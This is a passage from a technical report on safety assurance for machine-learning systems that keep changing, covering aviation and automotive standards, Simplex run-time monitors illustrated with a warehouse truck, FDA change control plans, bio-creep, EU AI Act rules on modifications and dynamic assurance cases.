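In June 2026, EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026). This addition does not in itself permit learning in flight, because a manufacturer can train a model this way in a simulator and freeze it before approval. The 2024 guidance also treats the type of learning and the freezing of the model as separate conditions.

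The aviation industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International, an American engineering association, is publishing as ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics, as ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first edition to "non-adaptive" models trained on labelled data, up to level C. It lists "preventing online learning" as a way of limiting risk. Once in service, a model counts as software and is either qualified or not, with no intermediate status for a model that has adjusted itself since it qualified.

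The draft also requires engineers to preserve the trained model's behaviour when they turn it into software for the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is about this step, which can alter a model's outputs without further learning.

The first SAE ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

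### Cars and industrial machines

The car industry's document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. It covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and deals with wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults that could make the vehicle behave dangerously. Unlike the aviation documents, it does not exclude online learning from its scope. ISO published it in December 2024 and had marked it for revision by February 2026.

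For machinery in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The truck's laser scanner would be a conventional safety function. TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. DIN describes part 1 as setting requirements for the same three uses, to be applied with existing functional safety standards. According to Serbia's standards catalogue, part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

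According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series applies to all types of AI unless a passage states otherwise. So it covers systems that keep learning in use, but their makers still have to show that the safety function works, which is much easier with a frozen model.

The strictest wording comes from pharmaceutical manufacturing. Qvents, an industry website, summarises guidance that applies only to static models that always give the same output for the same input. Under that guidance, models that keep learning should not be used in critical applications.

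### What freezing costs

Freezing the model saves a lot of work. The truck's staged tests take about 30 hours a year with annual versions, compared with about 1,560 hours with weekly ones. Each version of the detector also stays in use long enough to build up a meaningful service record.

The cost is that a frozen detector gets worse as the warehouse changes. Suppose it fails with probability *p*₀ in the conditions it was trained for, and that this probability rises by *r* every month as conditions move away from the training data. If *a* months pass between collecting the data and installing the detector, the time it can work before exceeding the limit *p*_max is

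*t* = (*p*_max − *p*₀) / *r* − *a*.

With a limit of 0.001, a starting value of 0.0006 and a rise of 0.0001 a month, the detector would stay within the limit for four months after the data were collected. Three months of testing and approval would leave one month of use. If testing and approval took all four months, the detector would reach the limit on the day it was installed, and the operator would have done better to test less or run the truck more slowly.

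Real drift is less regular than this. A detector trained on December footage and approved in March goes into use just as workers stop wearing winter coats, and it may be most useful the following December, when they are wearing them again.

Freezing also delays repairs. If someone discovers that the detector overlooks kneeling people, the operator has to keep running the truck as it is, restrict it or take it out of service until a new version is approved. The aviation draft allows a model to qualify with "open problem reports", which record known faults. This is reasonable for a minor fault, but slow and expensive approval tempts people to call a fault minor.

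Finally, a freeze has to cover the truck's map of earlier encounters as well as the detector's parameters.

### The Simplex architecture

In its guidance, EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to fully explain or verify a learned model, and sets out a separate block of measures for the remaining risk. One way to deal with that risk dates from the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade control software while the machine was running. They assumed that the upgrade might contain serious faults and looked for a way to make those faults harmless.

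A Simplex system has two controllers. One is complex and performs well, and may be a learned model. The other is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but works less efficiently. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. For the truck, a state consists of its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The system then repeats these steps many times a second:

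1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as driving on at full speed.
2. A monitor measures the current state and calculates which states the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If all of them are in *R*, the complex controller keeps control.
4. If any of them is outside *R*, a switch hands control to the simple controller.

The safety argument works by induction. The machine starts in *R*. At each check, either the machine will still be in *R* at the next check, or the simple controller takes over while it can still prevent an accident. The argument depends on the monitor's measurements, the calculation of *R* and the simple controller. It holds however well or badly the complex controller performs, even if that controller changes every week.

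ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft from the American standards organisation ASTM International, is based on the same idea. The 2017 edition was for drones, and the 2021 edition is for aircraft more generally. The standard's term for the method is run-time assurance. The learned part is the "complex function", and it is surrounded by a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all of which engineers verify by conventional means. They also have to make sure the monitor gets trustworthy inputs.

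On an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, the complex function would be the neural network and its steering controller. The monitor would compare the aircraft's position with the permitted distance from the centreline, the switch would act when the aircraft was about to exceed that distance, and the recovery function would apply the brakes. The difficulty is measuring the position. Asaadi and colleagues' model for estimating it learned from data, so using it as the monitor would add a second learned component to verify. A satellite positioning receiver would be easier to verify, if it were accurate enough.

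### A laser scanner on the truck

A better option for the truck is a safety-rated laser scanner, a sensor designed and certified for stopping machines. It sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It can't tell a person from a pallet. If anything is inside a set area, called the protective field, the scanner applies the brakes through its own wiring, without involving the computer that runs the detector. It also triggers a stop if it detects a fault in itself.

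The field has to be longer than the truck's stopping distance. If the truck drives at speed *v*, the scanner and brakes need *t* seconds to react and the truck then slows down at a rate *b*, that distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*.

Suppose the reaction takes 0.3 seconds and the truck then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 1.125 metres afterwards, or about 1.58 metres in total. That distance is enough if the person is standing still, but someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.88 metres before it stops.

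| Truck's speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 m | 1.28 m | 1.56 m |
| 1.0 | 0.80 m | 2.08 m | 2.88 m |
| 1.5 | 1.58 m | 2.88 m | 4.46 m |

The operator can therefore choose a fast truck with a long field, which will stop often in a crowded aisle, or a slow truck with a short field. Many such vehicles switch between several fields as their speed changes.

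In Simplex terms, the scanner is the monitor, the edge of the field is the switching rule and braking is the fallback. The detector remains useful because it recognises people from farther away, so the truck can slow down early and steer around them. If the detector misses someone, the truck still brakes when that person enters the field.

### How the assurance case changes

With the scanner installed, the truck can fail to stop only if the scanner system fails, where "scanner system" includes the brakes and any person the beam doesn't reach. This gives

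P(truck fails to stop) ≤ P(scanner system fails).

The detector's miss rate isn't in this formula. If the scanner system fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters, the truck meets its limit of 1 in 1,000 even if the detector misses everyone. The operator would have to assume that the detector and the scanner fail independently only if it multiplied their failure probabilities to make a stronger claim.

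| Part of the case | Detector alone | With the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of safety | 3,744 replayed recordings and 897 staged encounters | 30,000 staged stops triggered by the scanner |
| Main assumption | The recordings represent this week's encounters | The beam reaches everyone in time |
| Work after each retraining | Repeat the tests | Check that the scanner's wiring and settings are unchanged |
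| Effect of a worse detector | More collisions | More abrupt stops |

The operator has to stage the 30,000 stops because ordinary use provides little evidence about the scanner. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,250, and the truck otherwise stops before anyone enters the field, the scanner has to act on its own about once every 12.5 days. Collecting 30,000 such events would take more than a thousand years. But the operator has to stage the stops only once, because the results remain valid when the detector changes, as long as the scanner, brakes, speed and load stay within the tested limits.

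The safety argument now depends on the scanner rather than the detector, so critics should focus on the scanner. They could ask, for example, who is allowed to change the size of the field. They should also look for connections between the two parts. Suppose the operator tires of the truck stopping for pallets and lets the detector shrink the field whenever it recognises one. If the detector then mistakes a kneeling worker for a pallet, the scanner won't protect him. The bound no longer holds, and every retraining again affects the safety claim.

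EASA doesn't yet let manufacturers take full advantage of such designs. Aviation engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower assurance level when an independent one backs it up, but the 2024 guidance rules this out for anything inside the part of the system that contains the learned model. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the 2026 draft would allow a reduction of one level if the AI demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. For aircraft that operate without human involvement, the draft also introduces an independent "operational oversight system" to do the monitoring a person would otherwise do.

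### An override tested on collision-avoidance software

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested a related design at the German Aerospace Center, using simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

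The researchers trained networks of different shapes and compared their answers with every entry in the table. They stored the entries that the networks got wrong in a second, smaller table called a safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first. If the current situation is there, the system gives the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network.

The best networks were small, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each, and matched at least 97% of the data. Together with its safety net, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table, and the vertical one more than 10 times smaller. Both gave the same advice as the original at every point in the table.

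This is a strong result for a narrow problem. Both aircraft in the horizontal system always fly at 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the situations between them. An earlier study that Christensen and colleagues describe used formal proofs to cover whole regions of situations, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. "Correct" also means agreement with the original table, so any bad advice in the table still counts as correct.

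The design works because engineers already have the right answer for every entry. The truck's operator has no table of all possible camera images labeled by whether they contain people. A safety net also works for only one set of parameters, so after any retraining, engineers have to compare the new network with the whole table again and build a new net. A computer can do this automatically, but the network has nothing to learn from experience because its task is to copy a fixed table. The laser scanner is the better model for a system that keeps learning because it doesn't need a list of the detector's mistakes.

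### Late switches and needless stops

A monitor that acts too late gives no protection. Suppose the truck's operator sets the scanner's field to 2 metres at full speed, which is enough for a person standing still. The brakes then wear until they slow the truck at only 0.7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance rises to 2.06 metres, and it reaches the person. The scanner worked correctly, but the field size was based on an out-of-date calculation. The assurance case therefore needs regular brake tests, even though the learned part of the truck is no longer critical.

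The beam can also miss people. If it sweeps 20 centimetres above the floor, it will hit the legs of someone standing or kneeling, but it may pass over someone lying on the floor and under someone leaning down from a loading platform. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, no scanner can detect them early enough, so the truck has to drive slowly past such places.

Making a monitor more cautious causes needless stops. Under an overcast sky, the Bayesian model for the taxiing aircraft caught 99% of violations but had a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the aircraft were outside the limit 1% of the time, the share of genuine alarms would be

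0.99 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%.

About 20 of every 21 alarms would be false. Christensen and colleagues point out that the collision warning system in today's cockpits also often issues false alerts, which add to pilots' work.

False alarms can become a safety problem too. If the truck stops at every corner for a harmless pallet, workers will stop looking up when it brakes, and a supervisor under pressure may shrink the field or disconnect the scanner. The truck's assurance case could therefore include a claim about needless stops. The quality of the detector affects that claim, because a good detector lets the truck steer around obstacles early enough to keep them out of the field.

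Stopping also has to be safe. A truck can stand still almost anywhere, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another controller that can fly it. Verifying that controller can cost far more than verifying a brake.

### Properties that a simple monitor cannot check

The scanner works because the dangerous condition is a distance, which a simple device can measure before any harm occurs. Many claims about AI systems involve conditions that can't be measured so simply in advance.

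For software that looks for tumours in X-rays, a simple monitor could check that the image is sharp and shows a chest. To check whether a shadow is a tumour, the monitor would have to make the diagnosis itself, and if it could do that reliably, the learned model would be unnecessary. The fallback would be a doctor, but the radiologists in the mammography experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, so the doctor would at least have to decide before seeing the software's answer.

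A hospital can still limit what the software does. For example, it could let the software move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue but never remove any from it. A doctor would then still see an X-ray with a tumour the software missed, but later than if the software had flagged it. Each X-ray the software wrongly moves forward also delays the others.

Fairness is harder to monitor because it is a property of many decisions. An employer cannot tell from one rejected applicant whether its shortlisting software treats women and men equally. A monitor could hold back all decisions until the batch is complete, compare the selection rates for women and men, and pass the applications to human recruiters if the gap was 10 percentage points or more. But even if the true selection rate were 40% for both, chance alone would produce such a gap in about one in six batches of 100 women and 100 men.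 If the employer's definition of fairness compares qualified women with qualified men, the monitor would also need data on who is qualified, which is what the employer wanted the software to determine.

Aviation has similar limits. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of ways to certify machine learning for critical systems, which concluded that monitoring during use, formal proofs and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives.

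## Approving changes in advance

No simple monitor can catch a wrong diagnosis, and a frozen model can't learn from its mistakes, so medical device regulators also allow predetermined changes. Before the first approval, the manufacturer describes a change it plans to make later, the tests it will run and the results it will accept. The regulator judges this plan before the manufacturer runs the tests. If the regulator agrees, the manufacturer can make the change later without applying again.

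### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed an exception for planned changes to AI software in 2019, and Congress wrote one into law in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The newsletter of The FDA Group, a private consultancy, reports that the reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still recommends a plan in three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also covers when a change still requires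 a new application.

The same format would work for a warehouse truck, although the FDA doesn't regulate them. The table's middle column summarises the FDA's December 2024 edition, and the truck entries are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, whether people or software will install it, and whether all devices will get the same version | Every Monday, engineers install a detector retrained on the past week's footage from this warehouse. The camera and the detector's task stay the same. |
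| Modification protocol: data | How the manufacturer will collect and label data, and keep test data away from developers | Two people label each clip. One encounter in ten goes into a test set that the developers can't open. |
| Modification protocol: retraining | What triggers retraining, and which parts of the software may change | Only the parameters change. Every training set includes stored footage from other seasons. |
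| Modification protocol: performance | Tests and acceptance criteria, with comparisons to both the original version and the last one | The detector misses nobody in 3,744 recordings. Someone reviews every encounter that only an earlier version got right. |
| Modification protocol: updates | How the manufacturer will install the update, inform users, monitor the device and, if applicable, go back to an earlier version | Engineers install the detector while the truck is parked. They reinstall the old one if the truck fails to stop for someone. |
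| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect | Winter footage could make the detector worse at recognising people in summer clothes. The stored footage and the tests address this. |

The guidance isn't binding, and FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that manufacturers don't have to submit a plan. But once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

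If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not install the version. It may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is sensible if the test computer broke down, but it also gives the manufacturer some discretion over which failures count.

A change to the plan itself normally needs a new application. In that application, the manufacturer has to summarise the changes it has already made under the old plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The FDA's main opportunity to find a weak test is therefore before the first update.

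### What a plan can cover

The FDA considers several kinds of change suitable for advance approval, including retraining a model on more data of the same type, making it work with new scanner models, adding a limited new input such as the patient's age, and improving it for a particular group of patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for).

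The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. One analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover a thermal camera, or a version that patients use without a doctor. Another device sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability. This device's plan has no tests for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this ability.

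In a third example, the manufacturer of software for ventilator settings makes a change that is in its plan but requires a different method for deciding which answers are correct. This also requires a new application. Similarly, a plan for the truck could cover dark winter coats, but a plan with the old labelling rule would no longer apply once the site manager changed the rule for forklift drivers. Predetermined changes are therefore better suited to covariate shift than to concept drift.

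The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they are more complex. It uses "continuous learning" only for changes that software installs without human review, so the truck's Monday updates would count as manual. The agency suggests that manufacturers define "guardrails" that limit the range of possible updates, and discuss them with the agency before applying. It doesn't specify what makes a guardrail adequate, and in all six of its example devices the manufacturer makes the changes. For an online version of the truck's detector, one guardrail could be a permitted interval for each parameter, as in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method. Another could be an automatic test that every update must pass before it takes effect.

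A plan can also allow different versions at different sites if it explains which local conditions justify this. A company with trucks in 40 warehouses could then produce 2,080 detectors a year under one plan. Test results from one warehouse would not cover the detector in another, so the company would have to run the plan's tests on every detector.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve has changed under such a plan. The device analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and tell it apart from more than 200 related diseases. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which some do not survive. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for changing it.

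*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds another neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath) as well as the scan. If the age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, who had also been the test group for version 1's authorisation. The patient counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

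| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of the 83 patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: share of the 217 other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required a non-inferiority test, which a new version passes if the data show, with enough confidence, that it is at most a set margin worse than the old one. The margin here was 10 percentage points. The lower ends of the two intervals are −1.2 and −0.5, far above −10, so version 2 passed.

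This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 on patients like these, but not that it is better, because both intervals include zero. The versions gave the same answer for 290 patients and different answers for ten. The totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of those ten and version 1 about the other two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The two patients whom only version 1 classified correctly are negative flips.

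Ten points is also a wide margin for a tool that finds only 41% of cases, because a version 10 points worse would find about a quarter fewer patients than version 1. The plan limited this risk with absolute minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity.

Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can benefit from an easier group. But the patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the result may not hold for newer patients and scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent external validation, and at least one of them is affiliated with the maker, IMVARIA. If the company also tests versions 3 and 4 on these 300 patients, its developers will gradually learn which design choices do well on this group, even if they never use it for training.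 The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

The study is also weak evidence about continuous learning. It compared one planned revision of a locked model with its predecessor, whereas the truck's operator would need 52 such comparisons a year. Version 2's new network learned from the same group of patients as version 1, not from patients examined with Fibresolve since its release. Version 1 was also both the original version and the latest one before the update, so the study could not reveal a problem that appears only after several updates.

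### Bio-creep

Suppose a diagnostic tool starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each of five updates lowers it by 3 points.

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | – |
| 2 | 87% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 84% | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | 81% | −3 | −9 |
| 5 | 78% | −3 | −12 |
| 6 | 75% | −3 | −15 |

If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, with a margin of 10 points, all five updates can pass even though together they lose 15 points. If it compares each version with version 1, version 5 is outside the margin, and an earlier version might fail because the test also has to allow for statistical error. In general, with a margin of *m* points, comparing each version with the one before allows *k* updates to lose up to *k* × *m* points in total, while comparing each with version 1 limits the total loss to *m*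 points.

A series of approved updates can gradually make a device worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), where they simulated several policies for approving updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that didn't limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies that did limit that rate kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates. Simulations can't show how often real devices get worse this way.

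Frequent updates make the problem more serious. Suppose the truck's detector misses 4 people in 10,000 encounters, and the plan allows each weekly update to increase misses by up to 10%. If every update uses the full allowance, the detector exceeds the limit of 8 in 10,000 in claim 3 after eight weeks. After a year, it misses 4 × 1.1^52, or about 568 people in 10,000.

The FDA's recommendation to test against both the original version and the last one prevents this. A related rule applies to manufacturers that get permission by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they have to compare theirs with the version from before those changes, so they can't use a version that has got worse as a benchmark. The changed version can serve as a benchmark only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

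The comparison with the last version is still useful. If a tool improves from 60% to 80% over several updates and then falls to 65%, it is still better than the original, but it is 15 percentage points worse than the version it replaced.

A fixed reference also gets out of date. Suppose the truck's original detector, which learned from summer footage, misses 8 people in 10,000 in July and 30 in December. A new version that misses 25 in December is better than the original on the same footage but still misses about three times as many people as claim 3 allows. The plan therefore needs an absolute limit as well as the two comparisons. The operator also has to keep the original detector and run it on each new set of test recordings, because its score on old recordings can't be compared with a new version's score on recent ones.

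Even with a fixed limit, errors accumulate over many tests. If 52 detectors just bad enough to violate claim 3 were each tested on new recordings in a year, the chance that at least one would pass the replay by luck would be 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. To keep this yearly chance at 5%, the operator could reduce the chance for each test to about 0.1%, but each detector would then have to handle 8,681 recordings without a miss instead of 3,744. Statisticians have developed more efficient methods for long series of tests, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which isn't the case in a warehouse with seasons. The paper looks for approval procedures that work when the data shift.

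### Substantial modifications under the AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The July 2026 amendments did not change this definition, according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if only its current user will keep using it.

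Article 43(4) also contains a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The truck's changes could fall on either side of this line, assuming that these articles apply to it:

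| Change | Probably a substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planned Monday update that passes its tests | No | The first assessment covered it |
| A Monday update that fails its tests, but that the operator installs anyway | Yes, if it makes the detector too inaccurate for the Act | The plan covered only versions that pass |
| A new colour for the control panel | No | It was unplanned but doesn't affect compliance |
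| Use in a hospital, when the maker had specified warehouses | Yes | It alters the intended purpose |

The exception doesn't release the provider from its other duties. For example, a planned change still has to meet Article 15(4)'s requirements on feedback loops.

In the second row, the warehouse operator retrains the detector, but the truck's maker wrote the documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. If the operator goes beyond the maker's plan, it could take on these duties, including responsibility for the truck's conformity assessment.

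Khan and Saeed also discuss medical systems that depend on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may retrain. They consider it unresolved how to divide responsibility for monitoring and controlling such changes. The medical system's provider can hardly specify in advance a change that another company chooses, but it could require the supplier by contract to announce new versions, and it could test each one before switching to it.

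The EU and US systems differ in who judges the plan. The FDA reviews every change control plan before the manufacturer can use it. The AI Act lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves for many high-risk uses, including software that selects job applicants. A provider of such software can write a plan for future changes, decide that the plan is adequate, and rely on it to avoid further assessments. An authority may disagree later, but by then the software may have rejected many applicants.

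### Systems that are already in use

Under Article 111, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply generally come under those rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities also have a final deadline for compliance. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, treat a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

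This equivalence is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning. The definition of a substantial modification refers to what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, but an older system may never have had one under the Act. One interpretation is that nothing was planned, so the first retraining that affects accuracy brings the whole system under the Act. Another is that weekly retraining was part of the original design, so continuing it does not bring the system under the Act. Under the second interpretation, a truck sold shortly before the deadline could be running the five-hundredth version of its detector almost ten years later without ever having had a conformity assessment under the Act.

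The rule also gives companies a reason not to improve old systems. If a redesign would make the detector much better at finding kneeling people but would also bring the truck under the Act, the operator may keep the old design.

### Clause 9.3.4 of EN 18286

EN 18286, the harmonised standard for quality management under the Act, covers planned changes in more detail. The public draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), has a clause on "pre-determined changes" that names continuous learning as a case to which it can apply. According to the clause, the technical documentation can include:

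- a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance
- a way to identify the different versions
- a step-by-step procedure with data, test methods and numerical limits for acceptance
- an impact assessment that covers risks, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

This closely resembles the FDA's plan, so a manufacturer that sells in both markets could probably reuse much of its work. The important difference is that the clause uses the verb "can", which imposes no requirement. It also uses "can" for testing and documenting planned changes, so a provider that did neither would still conform to this part of the draft. The clause only recommends that providers give users certain information, such as a summary of current performance. Committees often revise the wording after a public enquiry, so providers should check clause 9.3.4 in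 the published edition before relying on it.

Other clauses of the draft do contain requirements. A provider "shall" have a process for managing changes, review the consequences of intended and unintended changes, and keep technical documentation that reflects all versions of the product, "including pre-determined changes". For the truck, this means 52 documented versions a year. An online detector that adjusted itself ten times a second for 16 hours a day would produce 576,000 sets of parameters daily, and the draft doesn't specify whether each one counts as a version.

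In the draft's example of a predetermined change, the provider tests "the AI system and its learning capability" during the conformity assessment. Testing the learning capability could mean running the retraining process on several past weeks of footage and checking each resulting detector. This would provide evidence about the process, but next Monday's detector would still be untested, so the provider would need to test each new version before installing it. The draft's clause describes that test only as an option.

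The standard's presumption of conformity covers the procedures that Article 17 requires for managing modifications, but it doesn't establish whether a particular update counts as predetermined under Article 43(4).

### What the rules leave open

The largest gap is how detailed the description of future changes has to be. The AI Act's annex on technical documentation requires a "detailed description" of predetermined changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant, without defining "detailed". The truck's maker could write either of these:

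- "The operator will retrain the detector regularly to improve its accuracy."
- "Every Monday, the operator will replace the detector's parameters after training on labelled footage from this site. The new detector must handle 3,744 recordings without a miss."

The first description fits almost any update, including one that makes the detector worse at recognising kneeling people, so approving it in advance would mean little. The second gives an assessor something to check, but it no longer applies if the operator changes the camera or adds footage from another site. A provider therefore has an incentive to write the broadest description that an assessor will accept. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and adds that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set. By this principle, the maker could include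 a new camera in the plan if the protocol included tests with that camera.

It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the European standards that could define this level more precisely are still missing. If the detector's misses rise from 6 to 8 in 10,000, nobody can look up whether it has crossed a legal limit. The most practical limit may be the accuracy the provider declared in the instructions for use. A provider that declares a lower accuracy then has more room for later versions to get worse.

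The Act doesn't name a version to compare updates with, so its text doesn't directly protect against bio-creep. The EN 18286 draft mentions the cumulative effect of planned changes, but only as something that documentation can include, and it names no reference version either. The Act, the draft and the FDA's guidance set no general limit on how many updates one plan may cover or how many years it may stay in use. An assessor who approves the truck's plan in 2028 may be approving a detector that engineers install in 2038, after ten years of changes to the warehouse.

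## Monitoring the system and revising its assurance case

An assessor who approves ten years of updates in advance relies on assumptions that may fail long before the plan ends. With a conventional assurance case, nobody notices a failed assumption until an engineer rereads the case. A dynamic assurance case links its claims and assumptions to operational data, so measurements can show when one no longer holds.

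### Claims with a measurement attached

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). They add variables for measurable facts, monitors that check them, and update rules of the form

condition ⇒ action.

In one of their examples, an argument holds only while air traffic stays below a certain density. If traffic exceeds that density, a rule removes the part of the argument that depends on this assumption. Another rule requires an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold.

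For the warehouse truck, the rules could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Part of the case | Measured quantity | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 2 (braking) | Stopping distance in a test every morning | More than 1.7 metres | Take the truck out of service |
| Claim 3 (performance) | People who appear on the ceiling cameras but whom the detector missed | Two in a week | Limit the truck to 0.5 metres per second; an engineer reviews the claim |
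| Assumption that the recordings are representative | Share of people in dark coats | Twice the share in the recordings | Mark claim 3 as unsupported until staff have added new recordings and repeated the replay |
| Claim 5 (deployment) | Fingerprint of the loaded parameters | Any mismatch | Stop the truck |

New data can also support the case. If the morning brake test gives the same result for a year, the operator no longer has to assume that the brakes are in the same condition as the tested ones.

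Thresholds are hard to choose when failures are rare. A detector that just meets claim 3, with 8 misses in 10,000 encounters, has on average 0.56 misses in a week of 700 encounters. The table gives the chance that a rule triggers in any one week:

| Misses needed to trigger the rule | Detector that just meets claim 3 | Detector four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 43% | 89% |
| 2 or more | 11% | 66% |
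| 3 or more | 2% | 39% |

The strictest rule would slow an acceptable truck down in almost half of all weeks, while the most lenient would usually fail to flag a detector that misses four times as many people as it should. The operator therefore also needs indicators that change before the detector misses anyone, such as the light level or the share of people wearing dark coats. If the truck has a laser scanner that can override the detector, the operator can also count the stops it makes for people the detector hadn't reported, since each one records a miss without an injury.

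### From proposals to practice

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as deliveries per hour, can fall without contradicting any safety claim. The standard largely lets the company choose its indicators and thresholds.

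DNV's *AssuranceOps* applies the idea to the automated pipelines that engineers use to train, release and monitor models. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, wants teams to revisit the assurance case whenever the system changes or new evidence arrives. In the paper's example, the claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog depends on its camera-based vision model and its navigation system. A new vision model would require new evidence about that model, but some of the evidence about navigation might remain usable.

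*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan et al., 2024) combines UL 4600's indicators with arguments that software can partly check, and applies them to the most capable general-purpose models. Its example is a safety case about a model's ability to help with cyber attacks. Such a case can become outdated even if the model stays the same, for instance when someone finds a better way to prompt it.

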